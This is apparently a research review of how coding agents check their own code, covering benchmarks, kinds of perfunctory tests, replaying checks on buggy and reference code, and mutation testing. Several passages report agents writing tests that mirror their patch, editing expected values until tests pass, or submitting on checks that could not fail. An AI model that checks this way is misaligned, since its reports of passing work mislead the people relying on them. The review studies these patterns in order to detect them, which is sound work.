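Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, studied errors that an agent has to think of for itself. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of code changes from 35 open-source projects in four programming languages. In each pair, the developers' first change introduced a defect and their second repaired it, a median of 88 days later. An agent receives only the task behind the first change. Hidden tests then check whether it completed that task and whether its code has the same defect.

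Eleven models completed the stated task 60.7% of the time on average, but completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, at 24.5%. One task changed the order of operations when a Python library builds a class. With the new order, the library read the output of a user's function twice. If that function was a generator, which yields its values only once, there was nothing left to read the second time. All eleven models missed this problem, which could be fixed with one line.

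Five of the models then received the later repair as an ordinary task, with the defect described, and fixed 91.2% of the defects. On the original tasks, the same five had avoided the defect and completed the work only 19.9% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the lower figure also requires success on the original task, but without that requirement the models still passed only 27.6% of the tests for the defect.

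Asking agents to take more care had mixed results. A prompt to consider unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score from 18.4% to 31.6% and lowered its success on the stated task by only 2 points. A self-review after submission raised Claude Opus 5's combined score to about 36%, but its success on the stated task fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on both measures with the edge-case prompt. In a networking library, the prompt led Claude Opus 5 to anticipate the later repair, but the model also made extra cleanup changes that broke the original task.

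These defects had all escaped human reviewers too, so they are harder to catch than a typical coding mistake. Foresight-SWE also doesn't record which checks the agents ran. Its results concern the earlier step of deciding what could go wrong and therefore what to test.

### Writing a verifier for every valid solution

An agent that tests its own patch can design the test around that patch. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead requires an agent to write a verifier, a program that judges any proposed solution to a task. The agent sees the same instructions and environment as someone solving the task. The benchmark has 222 tasks involving tool calls, code or changes to an environment's state. It scores the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions, of which 1,566 are valid. The invalid ones include partial work, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

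Across 19 models, the verifiers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted 21–70% of valid ones. Average acceptance was 79% for tool calls, 40% for code and 28% for state changes. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. At those rates, a verifier checking the agent that is right on 60 of 100 tasks would accept 43 results, about 95% of them correct, but would also reject 20 correct ones. An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to catch than the invalid solutions Yin and colleagues constructed.

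The average combines verifiers that work with verifiers that reject everything. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra runs, 68–75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every solution they were given, and these caused more than 93% of the false rejections. In one banking task, the agent's list of tools that a solution could use left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had tried to confirm that a correct solution would pass, but it had used up its 20 allowed executions and the trial failed. It submitted the verifier anyway and admitted that this test was incomplete.

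Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. In eight cases, no trial with a supposedly correct solution had passed. In the other eight, the agent had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For example, one verifier for a Django task rejected legitimate edits to `__init__.py` files, but none of the agent's trials edited such a file. More trials of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. More reasoning did not help much either, since raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting changed its overall score by about a point at most.

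Software written by people can misread test results too. Yin and colleagues had to exclude 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark, because its software counted skipped tests as passes.

### Whether checking is still the easier half

The classical argument that checking is easier than solving is based on search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with a verifier can generate solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between generating and verifying is the work of searching. The P versus NP question is whether an efficient method can always avoid that search. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) applies the idea to programming, where a model can guess at solutions because a separate, deterministic process can test them.

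In *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (2026), agents searched for the largest set of six-letter DNA sequences in which any two are at least three edits apart. They found a set of 120, while the established table guaranteed only 114. Finding the set was part of a five-week project, but a separate program could confirm that it met the requirement by comparing the sequences. The agents also kept notes on which parts of the search they had exhausted. They had no such test for the notes, and incorrect ones kept them from finding an improvement for three weeks.

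The Qwen Team argues the opposite in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), saying that checking has become harder than doing the task for coding agents because tests capture only part of what people want and training widens the difference. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that work on self-improvement generally assumes models are better at verification than generation, although some studies have found the reverse. Li's result gives some support to the Qwen Team's view, as do older experiments by Song and colleagues on mathematics problems. In those experiments, the gap between verification and generation shrank when a stronger model generated the answers and the verifier stayed the same.

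The two views largely concern different tasks. The classical argument applies when an exact verifier already exists, but a coding agent usually has to work out what counts as a failure before it can test for one. With a bug report, the agent doesn't have to work much of this out, because the report describes something it can reproduce. Results on Foresight-SWE suggest that when nobody has mentioned a defect, thinking of it is harder than fixing it. Training an agent to check therefore looks most promising on tasks that come with an observable failure. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained coding agents both on tasks with an observable failure and on tasks without one.

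The possible gain also shrinks as agents get better, because p(1 − p) falls. If an agent is right 95% of the time and its check accepts correct work 40 percentage points more often than wrong work, one fresh attempt at each rejected task raises its accuracy only to 96.9%. But over 20 independent requests, that would raise the chance of getting all of them right from 36% to 53%.

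## Recognising perfunctory checks by coding agents

Before rewarding an agent for checking its work, a developer needs to tell substantive checks from perfunctory ones in the run logs. Counting the tests an agent writes does little to distinguish them, though it is the simplest approach.

Chen and colleagues studied agent-written tests in 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human reviewers. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in only 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Within a model, test writing was also about as common in failed tasks as in solved ones. Kimi wrote test files in 97.5% of the tasks it solved and 97.8% of those it failed. The models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

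Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files.

| Model | Prompt change | Tasks that switched as asked (%) | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after, of 500 | 95% interval for the change (points) | Input tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2 | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8 | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7 |
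| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0 | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6 | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9 |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals do not rule out a real loss when Kimi and DeepSeek stopped writing tests. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt. An agent that writes no test file can still run the project's existing tests or a one-line command, so the experiment measured the value of new test files rather than of checking in general.

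To judge a check, a developer has to look at what it ran and when. Most of the examples below use the Django bug in which calling `flush` on `OutputWrapper` did nothing.

### Printing values without testing them

```
wrapper.write("Working...")
wrapper.flush()
print("After flush:", out.getvalue())
print("Test passed")
```

If `out` is an ordinary in-memory text buffer, this script prints the same text on the original code, the faulty Qwen patch and a correct patch. In the log, this kind of perfunctory check appears as a success message from a script with no assertion or other condition that could have made it fail.

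Across the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a runtime value and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. They left out prints of fixed text, such as "Test passed". Between 19% and 25% of the prints they counted reported an exception or the status of an operation. These can be misleading when they hide a crash:

```
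try:
    wrapper.flush()
except Exception as exc:
    print("Error:", exc)
```

This script exits normally even if `flush` raises an error. Someone reading the log should therefore look for error text in the output of commands that appear to have succeeded.

### Testing only that something exists

```
from django.core.management.base import OutputWrapper
wrapper = OutputWrapper(out)
assert wrapper is not None
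assert callable(wrapper.flush)
```

Every line here also works on the original code, because `flush` already existed. A perfunctory check like this can be recognised by its assertions, which only test that something exists, has the right type or imports successfully. Listing a file to show that it exists is equally weak when the task was to correct its contents.

About 15–20% of the assertions that Chen and colleagues examined were of this kind, depending on the model. Another 52–60% compared a result with an exact expected value, which is a stricter test if the expected value is right.

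Whether such a command is perfunctory depends on the task. Luo and colleagues studied an agent that had to complete a proof in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step. Compiling the file was a substantive check because the compiler tests the proof itself. The check exposed a mistake in the agent's first attempt, and the agent repaired it.

### Tests that repeat the patch's mistake

An agent that has misread the flush report and made every `write` call flush the output might test its patch like this:

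```
wrapper.write("Working...")
assert out.flushes == 1
```

The bug report is about calling `flush`, but the test never calls it. This mismatch is the sign that the test doesn't reproduce the bug, even though it fails on the original code and passes on the agent's patch. The test would also fail on a correct patch, where `write` doesn't flush.

The agent can also take the expected value from its own code:

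```
expected = round(price * 1.2, 2)    # copied from the patch
assert total(price) == expected
```

When a test takes its expected value from the code it checks, an error in the code's formula makes both sides of the comparison wrong in the same way. In the log, the expected value appears only after the agent has written or run the code, and nothing in the request supports it. The agent's explanation may also show this. In an early example from *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model rejected an assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value the model had taken from the implementation.

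*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing faulty code weakens the tests a model writes. Five models wrote solutions to short Python tasks. The researchers kept wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests, then had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no difference.

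Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied the same problem in larger projects. They took 145 accepted code changes and made mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberate fault. They kept the mutants that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both versions.

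| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Passes | Fails | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Passes | Passes | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Fails | Fails | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

Only tests in the first row reveal the fault. Tests in the second row treat the faulty behaviour as correct, and they were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as those in the first. In one SciPy mutant, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser. The model's test asserted that calling the function with its default settings raises an error, so it passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code.

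Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing ones. A new test that expects ordinary use to raise an error is therefore worth checking if the request doesn't mention that error.

The rule for accepting tests was part of the cause. Haiku revised each test for up to six rounds, until the test passed on the faulty code and ran the changed lines. Many test-generation tools use this rule, but a test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The fault-revealing tests in the table were still failing when the rounds ran out, so a tool that used the rule would have discarded them. A coding agent can make the same mistake when its new test fails. The sign is that the agent changes the test's expected value but not the code, and the test then passes. Sometimes the test was wrong, but then the request should support the new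 value.

The faults were artificial and Haiku is a small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger agents. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also describes models treating faulty behaviour as intended, and adds that the share of buggy code a test runs does not necessarily indicate whether the test will detect the bug. One way to keep a model from treating faulty behaviour as intended is to hide the code. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a model receives an input that triggers the fault and works out the expected result from the task description alone.

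### Mocks that replace the behaviour in question

A mock is a stand-in for part of a program. Developers use mocks to keep a test from depending on a database or a network, for example. The test tells them nothing if the mock replaces the code they want to test:

```
wrapper = MagicMock()
wrapper.flush()
wrapper.flush.assert_called_once()
```

`MagicMock` accepts any call and records it, so this test passes without running any of Django's code. The counting script for the flush bug also uses a stand-in, but it replaces the underlying output and keeps the real `OutputWrapper`. Signs of an empty test are a mock with the name of the function the agent was supposed to fix, or assertions that only check the mock's own calls.

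Some mocked tests check one behaviour well but leave another untested. In a commit to the machine-learning project mlflow, a test replaces the function `mlflow.evaluate` with a mock, calls `mlflow.genai.evaluate` without an optional input and asserts that the mock received one call. This checks whether `mlflow.genai.evaluate` accepts the data and passes it on, but not whether the evaluation works.

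Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. Some of this difference reflects which projects use agents. Within repositories that had at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In repositories with 10–49 agent commits, it was 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. They identified mocks from names in the code and did not measure whether the tests could detect faults. Their results are a reason to inspect mocks in agents' tests, but don't show that those tests are worse.

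### Running unrelated tests or an earlier version

After editing the command-line tools, an agent might run Django's template tests:

```
python tests/runtests.py template_tests
```

Tests that don't run the changed code would probably pass with or without the fix. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the changed files with the code that the tests run. The reviewer can also check how many tests ran, because some test runners report success even when a mistyped filter selects no tests.

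Even relevant tests can miss many faults. Before generating new tests, Charoosaei and colleagues ran the existing tests that exercise each altered function. These detected 59% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and only 16% in pandas. The true detection rates are higher, because some of the undetected mutants behave exactly like the original program. Even so, passing the existing tests is not strong evidence that new behaviour is right, especially in a project with weak tests.

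A good check can also become out of date:

```
python repro.py      # passes
sed -i 's/self._out.flush()/self.flush()/' django/core/management/base.py
submit
```

Here the last edit makes the new `flush` method call itself, so the submitted code fails even though the reproduction script passed just before that edit. The sign of this problem is an edit to the project after the last passing check.

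A check run after an edit can still test the old code if the program was already running. For example, if an agent starts a web server, edits the code and then requests a page, the old version may produce the response. In their instructions for a model that demonstrates good checking, Luo and colleagues require evidence from a new process where that could affect the result. They also require the agent to inspect the final state again after any check that can itself alter files or data.

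### What agents' checks catch

Luo and colleagues also measured how well agents check their work in practice. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three language models read each log and identified the command after which a complete solution first existed, usually by majority vote. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was correct before the agent checked or repaired it. The replay gave a usable result in 98% of cases.

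The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, but even listing an output file counted as a check. On average, the checks exposed an error in 61.4% of wrong solutions and found none in 90.3% of correct ones. A correct solution was therefore about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.903 / (1 − 0.614)). Because only 32% of first solutions were correct, a solution that passed still had about a 52% chance of being right.

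That ratio is much higher than the 1.04 for passing local test runs on BOBA-Bench. The tasks differ, but timing probably matters too, because Luo and colleagues looked at first solutions, while BOBA-Bench counts errors that remained after the agents had finished checking and repairing. The 61.4% may also overstate how well the agents did, because it includes errors that appeared in the output but that the agents initially overlooked.

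| Model | First solution correct (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) | Passed solutions that were correct (%) | Caught errors repaired (%) | Final solution correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Average of all ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

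The stronger models in the table caught a smaller share of their wrong solutions, possibly because their mistakes were subtler. They were much better at repairing the errors they caught, which helps explain why their final results were better.

To improve checking, Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen models on demonstrations by GLM-5.2, a stronger model. A Qwen model first produced a complete solution. GLM-5.2 then took over in the same environment, checked the solution, repaired any errors and checked again. The researchers kept only runs that passed the official grader and trained the Qwen model on GLM-5.2's part. They also removed the instructions for checking, so the trained model had to check its work without being told to.

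Training only on checking and repair raised success on Terminal-Bench from 26.6% to 36.3% for the 9B model, from 46.4% to 63.3% for the 27B model and from 38.2% to 49.8% for a 35B model. Training on complete GLM-5.2 runs for the same tasks gave 27.7%, 55.1% and 45.3% respectively. On SWE-bench Verified, training on complete runs cut the 9B model's success from 62.0% to 36.1%, whereas training only on checking and repair left it at 59.8%.

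A likely reason for the difference is that the weaker model learned from its own kinds of mistakes. In a separate test, the 9B model reached 33.3% success after training on demonstrations that began from its own solutions, compared with 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had written the solutions too. The trained models also produced better first solutions, so checking doesn't explain the whole improvement. These success rates don't distinguish better error detection from better repair.

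### Forcing an agent to check

A developer can also change the scaffold to require a check. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose such changes and tested them on a few long tasks. For coding, they started with Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and hard Terminal-Bench tasks. Their record includes many checks that the search for changes did not keep.

| Added check | Result on development tasks | Cost relative to Claude Code |
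|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and grades a check for each requirement | Gains on two tasks, new losses | 1.9 times |
| The agent writes and grades its own probes before the fix | No difference | 1.3 times |
| A gate acts once when the agent tries to stop | No difference | Not reported |
| The agent must fill in a written record before its first edit | No gain | Not reported |
| A separate model reviews the finished work | No hidden test improved, one new loss | 2.1 times |
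| A separate model tries to break the finished code | Two tasks improved | 18–43 times the tokens |

According to the development notes, self-graded checks failed because the agent wrote checks that mirrored its fix, used "the code's own formula as EXPECTED", or dismissed a failing check as a fault in the test. The stop gates were weak because they acted only once and were only advisory. A log can therefore contain a completed checklist and a response to the gate without any new evidence that the code works.

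The separate reviewer found real bugs, but its findings did not increase the number of hidden tests that passed, perhaps because the agent did not fix the bugs or the hidden tests did not cover them.

The search did keep a gate for repair tasks that requires the agent, before its first edit, to state a condition the code must preserve and write a script to test it. Together with three other additions, this gate raised the share of hidden tests passed from 63.7% to 70.3% on eight new tasks. The gate may have contributed little. In development, written repair instructions already led the agent to do both steps before editing, so the gate had no edits to block. On two tasks it never acted because the agent made its edits through scripts that the gate did not detect. Parashar and colleagues used only seven coding tasks for development, so some of the smaller differences between checks could be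 due to chance.

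## Testing whether a check could have failed

Signs in a run log only suggest that a check was perfunctory. Running the same check on code that still has the bug is a more direct test. If the check passes there too, the agent's earlier pass was no evidence that the bug was gone. Bug-fixing tasks already include such code, since the project's original version contains the reported bug.

### Replaying a check on three versions of the code

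Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, turned this idea into a procedure called BSG-VA. The letters B, S and G stand for the buggy original, the state of the agent's code when it ran the check, and the "gold" or reference fix. The procedure has four steps:

1. Whenever the agent runs a check, save the command, its output and the state of the project's files at that moment.
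2. Split the agent's changes into a production patch, which holds its edits to the program, and a test-only patch, which holds the test files, scripts and sample data it made for checking.
3. Make a fresh copy of each version of the code and add the test-only patch to it.
4. Run the saved command on each copy and compare the results.

The replay on the original code is useful only if the agent's test edits are separated from its production edits. Including the production edits would remove the bug from the copy, and leaving out the test files would make the command fail because its script was missing. When the agent has run one of the project's existing tests unchanged, the test-only patch is empty and the replay works the same way.

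| Original buggy code | Agent's code | Reference fix | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The check detects the reported bug and accepts the developers' solution |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The check detects the bug but also rejects the developers' solution, because it depends on a detail of the agent's patch |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The check could not have exposed the reported bug, though it might expose new damage |
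| Pass | Pass | Fail | The check accepts behaviour that the developers' fix changed, so the pass is misleading |

Xu and Wu give the example of a date-formatting routine that handles locales (language and regional settings) wrongly. The agent edits the routine, writes a test asserting that the output is a string, and sees it pass. To fill in the details, suppose French users should see "5 mars 2026" and German users "5. März 2026", but the original code gives both "5 March 2026". The agent's patch changes only the French output, to "05 mars 2026". Here are four possible checks, with their results on the original code, the agent's code and the reference fix:

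```
fr = format_date(date(2026, 3, 5), locale="fr")
de = format_date(date(2026, 3, 5), locale="de")

assert isinstance(fr, str)      # pass, pass, pass
assert "mars" in fr             # fail, pass, pass
assert fr == "05 mars 2026"     # fail, pass, fail
assert "March" in de            # pass, pass, fail
```

The type assertion passes in every case because the routine always returned a string. The check for "mars" detects the bug. The assertion with the leading zero also detects it, but would reject the developers' own fix. The assertion about German treats the buggy output as correct. Although the "mars" check has the best pattern of results in the table, the agent's patch is wrong for German users.

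The whole procedure requires the reference fix, so it suits research and training better than everyday use. But an agent can always set its production edits aside and run its check on the original code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applies this two-version comparison to performance fixes, where a test that already passes on the slow code wouldn't fail if the improvement were lost.

### How often a passing check misses the bug

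Xu and Wu replayed 3,730 checks from 643 rollouts by GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues filed after the model's training data ended. Of the replayed checks, 2,548 had passed when the agent ran them and gave usable results on replay. Among these, 1,007 failed on the original buggy code and passed on the reference fix, 370 failed on both, 1,141 passed on all three versions of the code, and 30 were misleading. The last two groups, 46.0% of the 2,548, would also have passed on the original buggy code.

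Many of these checks were still useful as regression tests, but they become a problem when an agent has no other evidence. In 23.8% of the rollouts without any feedback, the agent submitted a patch after one or more usable passes, none of which came from a check that failed on the buggy code. In 72.9%, it had run at least one check that failed on the buggy code.

The 46.0% may be too high as a measure of all the checking an agent does, because Xu and Wu started counting after the first production edit. If an agent reproduced the bug before that edit and never reran the script, they didn't count the reproduction. The figure also combines ordinary rollouts with rollouts in which the agent received messages about its checks.

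Patches passed the hidden tests more often when the agent's evidence was better. When Xu and Wu added evidence quality to a statistical model that predicted which patches would pass, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This association may not be causal, because an easy bug may be both easier to test for and easier to fix.

### Telling the agent what the replay showed

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents would check their work better if they knew the replay results. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, it received no messages. In the second, each passing check triggered a fixed reminder that a pass may cover only part of the issue and that the agent should consider whether the check is sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the third, the scaffold replayed the check on the original code, told the agent whether it passed there too, and gave similar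 advice. This message did not leak the reference fix or the hidden tests, since the agent already had the original code.

| Share of rollouts (%) | No message | Fixed reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with passing checks, none of which detected the bug | 23.8 | 21.4 | 13.6 |
| Ran at least one check that detected the bug | 72.9 | 75.8 | 83.2 |
| Passed the hidden tests | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.8 |

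Compared with the reminder, the replay result reduced submissions backed only by uninformative passes by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). Xu and Wu had decided beforehand that 10 points was the smallest effect of practical interest, so the benefit is real but may be too small to matter. Repair success did not change detectably (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −3.7 to +4.7). The replays added a median of only 11 seconds per rollout.

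Two smaller replications on 20 of the tasks gave weaker results. The first used a scaffold that requires a plan and a verification phase before submission. Only 8.3% of its rollouts without messages ended on uninformative passes, compared with 18.9% for the same tasks in the ordinary scaffold, which left little to improve. The replay result lowered the rate by 3.1 points more than the reminder did, a difference that could be chance. The second replication used GPT-5.6 Terra, another model from the same family, whose rate without messages was 40.5%. The reminder alone lowered that rate by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result brought no detectable benefit, although the interval was about 37 points wide. A reminder is also simpler to install, so it is reasonable to try first.

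Comparing the patched and unpatched code did raise repair success when software used the result to choose among patches. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries up to eight combinations of edit location and repair approach. It runs the agent's reproduction script with and without each patch. If the script passes both times, the search drops the patch and stops trying that location. If the script passes only with the patch, the search can stop. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this search solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and took about half as many steps. Leaving out the run on unpatched code lowered the result to 47.4%.

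The experiments used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison with Xu and Wu is only rough. One plausible explanation is that an agent that receives a message still has the same patch and the same understanding of the bug, whereas a search can discard both and start again from a different point.

### Missing functions and flaky tests

A check can fail on the original code for reasons unrelated to the bug. Suppose the agent's patch adds a helper called `month_name` and its test imports that helper:

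```
from dates import month_name
assert isinstance(month_name(3, "fr"), str)
```

On the original code, the import fails before Python reaches the assertion. Recording this as "fail, pass" would wrongly credit a type check with detecting the bug. If the reference fix lacks the helper that the test imports, the test fails there too.

Xu and Wu therefore set aside replays that fail for this reason. The 370 checks whose replays gave no usable result include these failures, as well as timeouts and setup failures. *ExecCritic* (2026) similarly keeps a generated test only if it "fails cleanly" on the original code. Mohsin and colleagues go further and count only failed assertions as detections. That rule is safe, but it misses bugs that show up as crashes. For those, a reviewer has to compare the error with the one in the bug report.

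The usual remedy is to test through a function that exists in every version, here `format_date`. Tests used for grading need the same precaution. *SWE-sweep* (2026) describes a test that imports `_r_quote`, a helper introduced by the developers' fix. An equally correct patch without a separate helper would fail that test.

Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others without any change to the code, can also produce false patterns. According to research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026), they account for 2–16% of test failures in large software projects. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and the installation of dependencies among the causes. Agents may be especially prone to writing such tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged agents' tests as potentially flaky more often than human-written ones (average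 rate 0.435 against 0.301), mainly because they used random values or accessed files. Many of the flagged tests may be stable, however.

To see how a flaky test can mislead, suppose a test passes 90% of the time regardless of the code. After it passes once for the agent, the chance that the three replays come out as fail, pass, pass is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%

Xu and Wu ran each replay once and discarded a check if its result on the agent's own code changed, which happened 15 times. That rule would catch the test in this example only 10% of the time. Running the test three times on each version and requiring consistent results would cut the chance of the false pattern to about 0.05%.

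### Making wrong versions on purpose

If the agent's task is to add a feature, there is no buggy earlier version to test against. Every test of the new feature fails on the original code because the feature isn't there. A developer can instead make copies of the agent's finished code, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault. A good test should pass on the agent's code and fail on the mutants. A mutant that passes the test is said to survive.

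Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, give an example that looks like this when translated into Python:

```
def adjacent(a, b):
    touching = a.end == b.start or b.end == a.start
    return touching and not overlaps(a, b)

assert adjacent(Interval(0, 10), Interval(10, 20))
assert not adjacent(Interval(0, 10), Interval(5, 20))
```

A mutant changes `a.end == b.start` to `a.end <= b.start`. Both assertions still pass, but the mutant wrongly treats 0–10 and 15–20 as adjacent. A test with those two intervals catches the fault. It doesn't run any branch that the earlier tests missed, so a coverage report would show no improvement.

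Rahman and colleagues forced individual branches in the code of eleven open-source Java projects to go the other way, then reran the tests. For 18% of the branch outcomes the tests covered, no test failed. Of these undetected changes, 53% had no effect on the path the program took on the existing inputs, while the other 47% altered the path without making any test fail.

A test that catches every mutant in a small sample may still miss others. Mohsin and colleagues, who also use mutants as a training reward, give a bound for this case. Let ρ be the share of all such mutants that would survive the test. The probability that the test catches M randomly chosen mutants in a row is (1 − ρ)^M. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for ρ gives a 95% upper bound on the survival rate:

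ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

If the test catches all 20 mutants, the upper bound on its miss rate is 13.9%, so it could still miss about one mutant in seven. With 8 mutants, the bound is 31.2%, and with 64 it is 4.6%. The test must catch all of at least 59 mutants to bring the bound below 5%.

The bound assumes that the test was fixed before anyone drew the mutants. If an agent sees which mutants survive and strengthens its test until none do, those mutants are no longer a fair sample, and the developer needs fresh ones. The draws must also be independent, because twenty small variations on one changed comparison provide less evidence than twenty unrelated faults.

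The bound covers only faults from the same source as the mutants. After training, Mohsin and colleagues' model wrote tests that rejected 91% of mutants made by familiar rules but only 74% of wrong patches that other systems had produced naturally. Mutants can also be too easy to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), models wrote mutants for short Python tasks without seeing the existing tests, which already caught 54–87% of the mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that only mutants resembling real bugs provide meaningful information about a test.

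Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so they survive any test, however strong. No general procedure can identify them all. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that they make up 4–39% of mutants in real software, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* treats their share as negligible. A developer should therefore read the surviving mutants before concluding that a test is weak. When a grading suite exists, Mohsin and colleagues avoid most of the problem by discarding any mutant that passes it.

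Mutation testing cannot show whether the agent's original code was correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* explains that it requires tests that pass on the starting code, which excludes any test that exposes a bug already there. If an agent's code wrongly adds a leading zero to French dates, the agent might write a test requiring "05 mars 2026". That test would catch every mutant that dropped the zero, so it would score well while enforcing the mistake.

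### When a wrong patch gives the same pattern as a right one

For bug fixes, the best pattern in the replay table is fail, pass, pass. Gao showed with the Django flush bug that a wrong patch can produce it too. The incorrect Qwen patch, which flushes only on writes, gives this pattern on Django's own test, and so does a correct patch that a Devstral model wrote in two other runs. A rule based only on the three results therefore cannot distinguish the two patches.

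To tell them apart, Gao recorded which line of the test caused each flush. With the Qwen patch, no flush came from the explicit call to `flush`. Gao then changed the test to clear its record of earlier flushes just before that call. The Qwen patch failed the changed test and the Devstral patch passed. The counting script for this bug works for the same reason.

With the correct patch in place, the assertion in Django's test still passed after Gao deleted the explicit flush call from the test, apparently because Python flushes an output object when it discards it. The assertion failed once the test also kept the object in use. Flushing during cleanup is legitimate, but it comes too late for a user waiting to see "Working..." on the screen.

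Gao notes that this case does not refute BSG-VA, which records more than three results. One pair of patches also cannot show how common the problem is. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on a larger scale. It had coding agents write tests for 619 reported issues and ran each issue's tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix for 59.3% of issues. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9.2% of issues, the best result of any agent.

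This standard is strict because a single misjudged patch counts as a failure, and Lu and colleagues had removed the issues that agents found easiest to reproduce. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. A correct patch was at least 4.4 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.502 / (1 − 0.886)), so passing was fairly good evidence that a patch was correct. Failing was much weaker evidence that a patch was wrong, because about half of the correct patches also failed.

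In one issue, the Caddy web server failed to start when a global setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that got the order wrong. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue report doesn't mention either behaviour, so it is debatable whether the patch with the wrong order should count as wrong.

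An agent also has to interpret its results correctly. Gao gave two models records of test runs, some complete and some missing the result, and asked what each record established. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but 16 of the answers misreported facts in the record and another 11 claimed more than the record supported. The sample was small, with 16 checks from nine groups of tasks, but it shows that a model can reach the correct verdict while misreporting the evidence.

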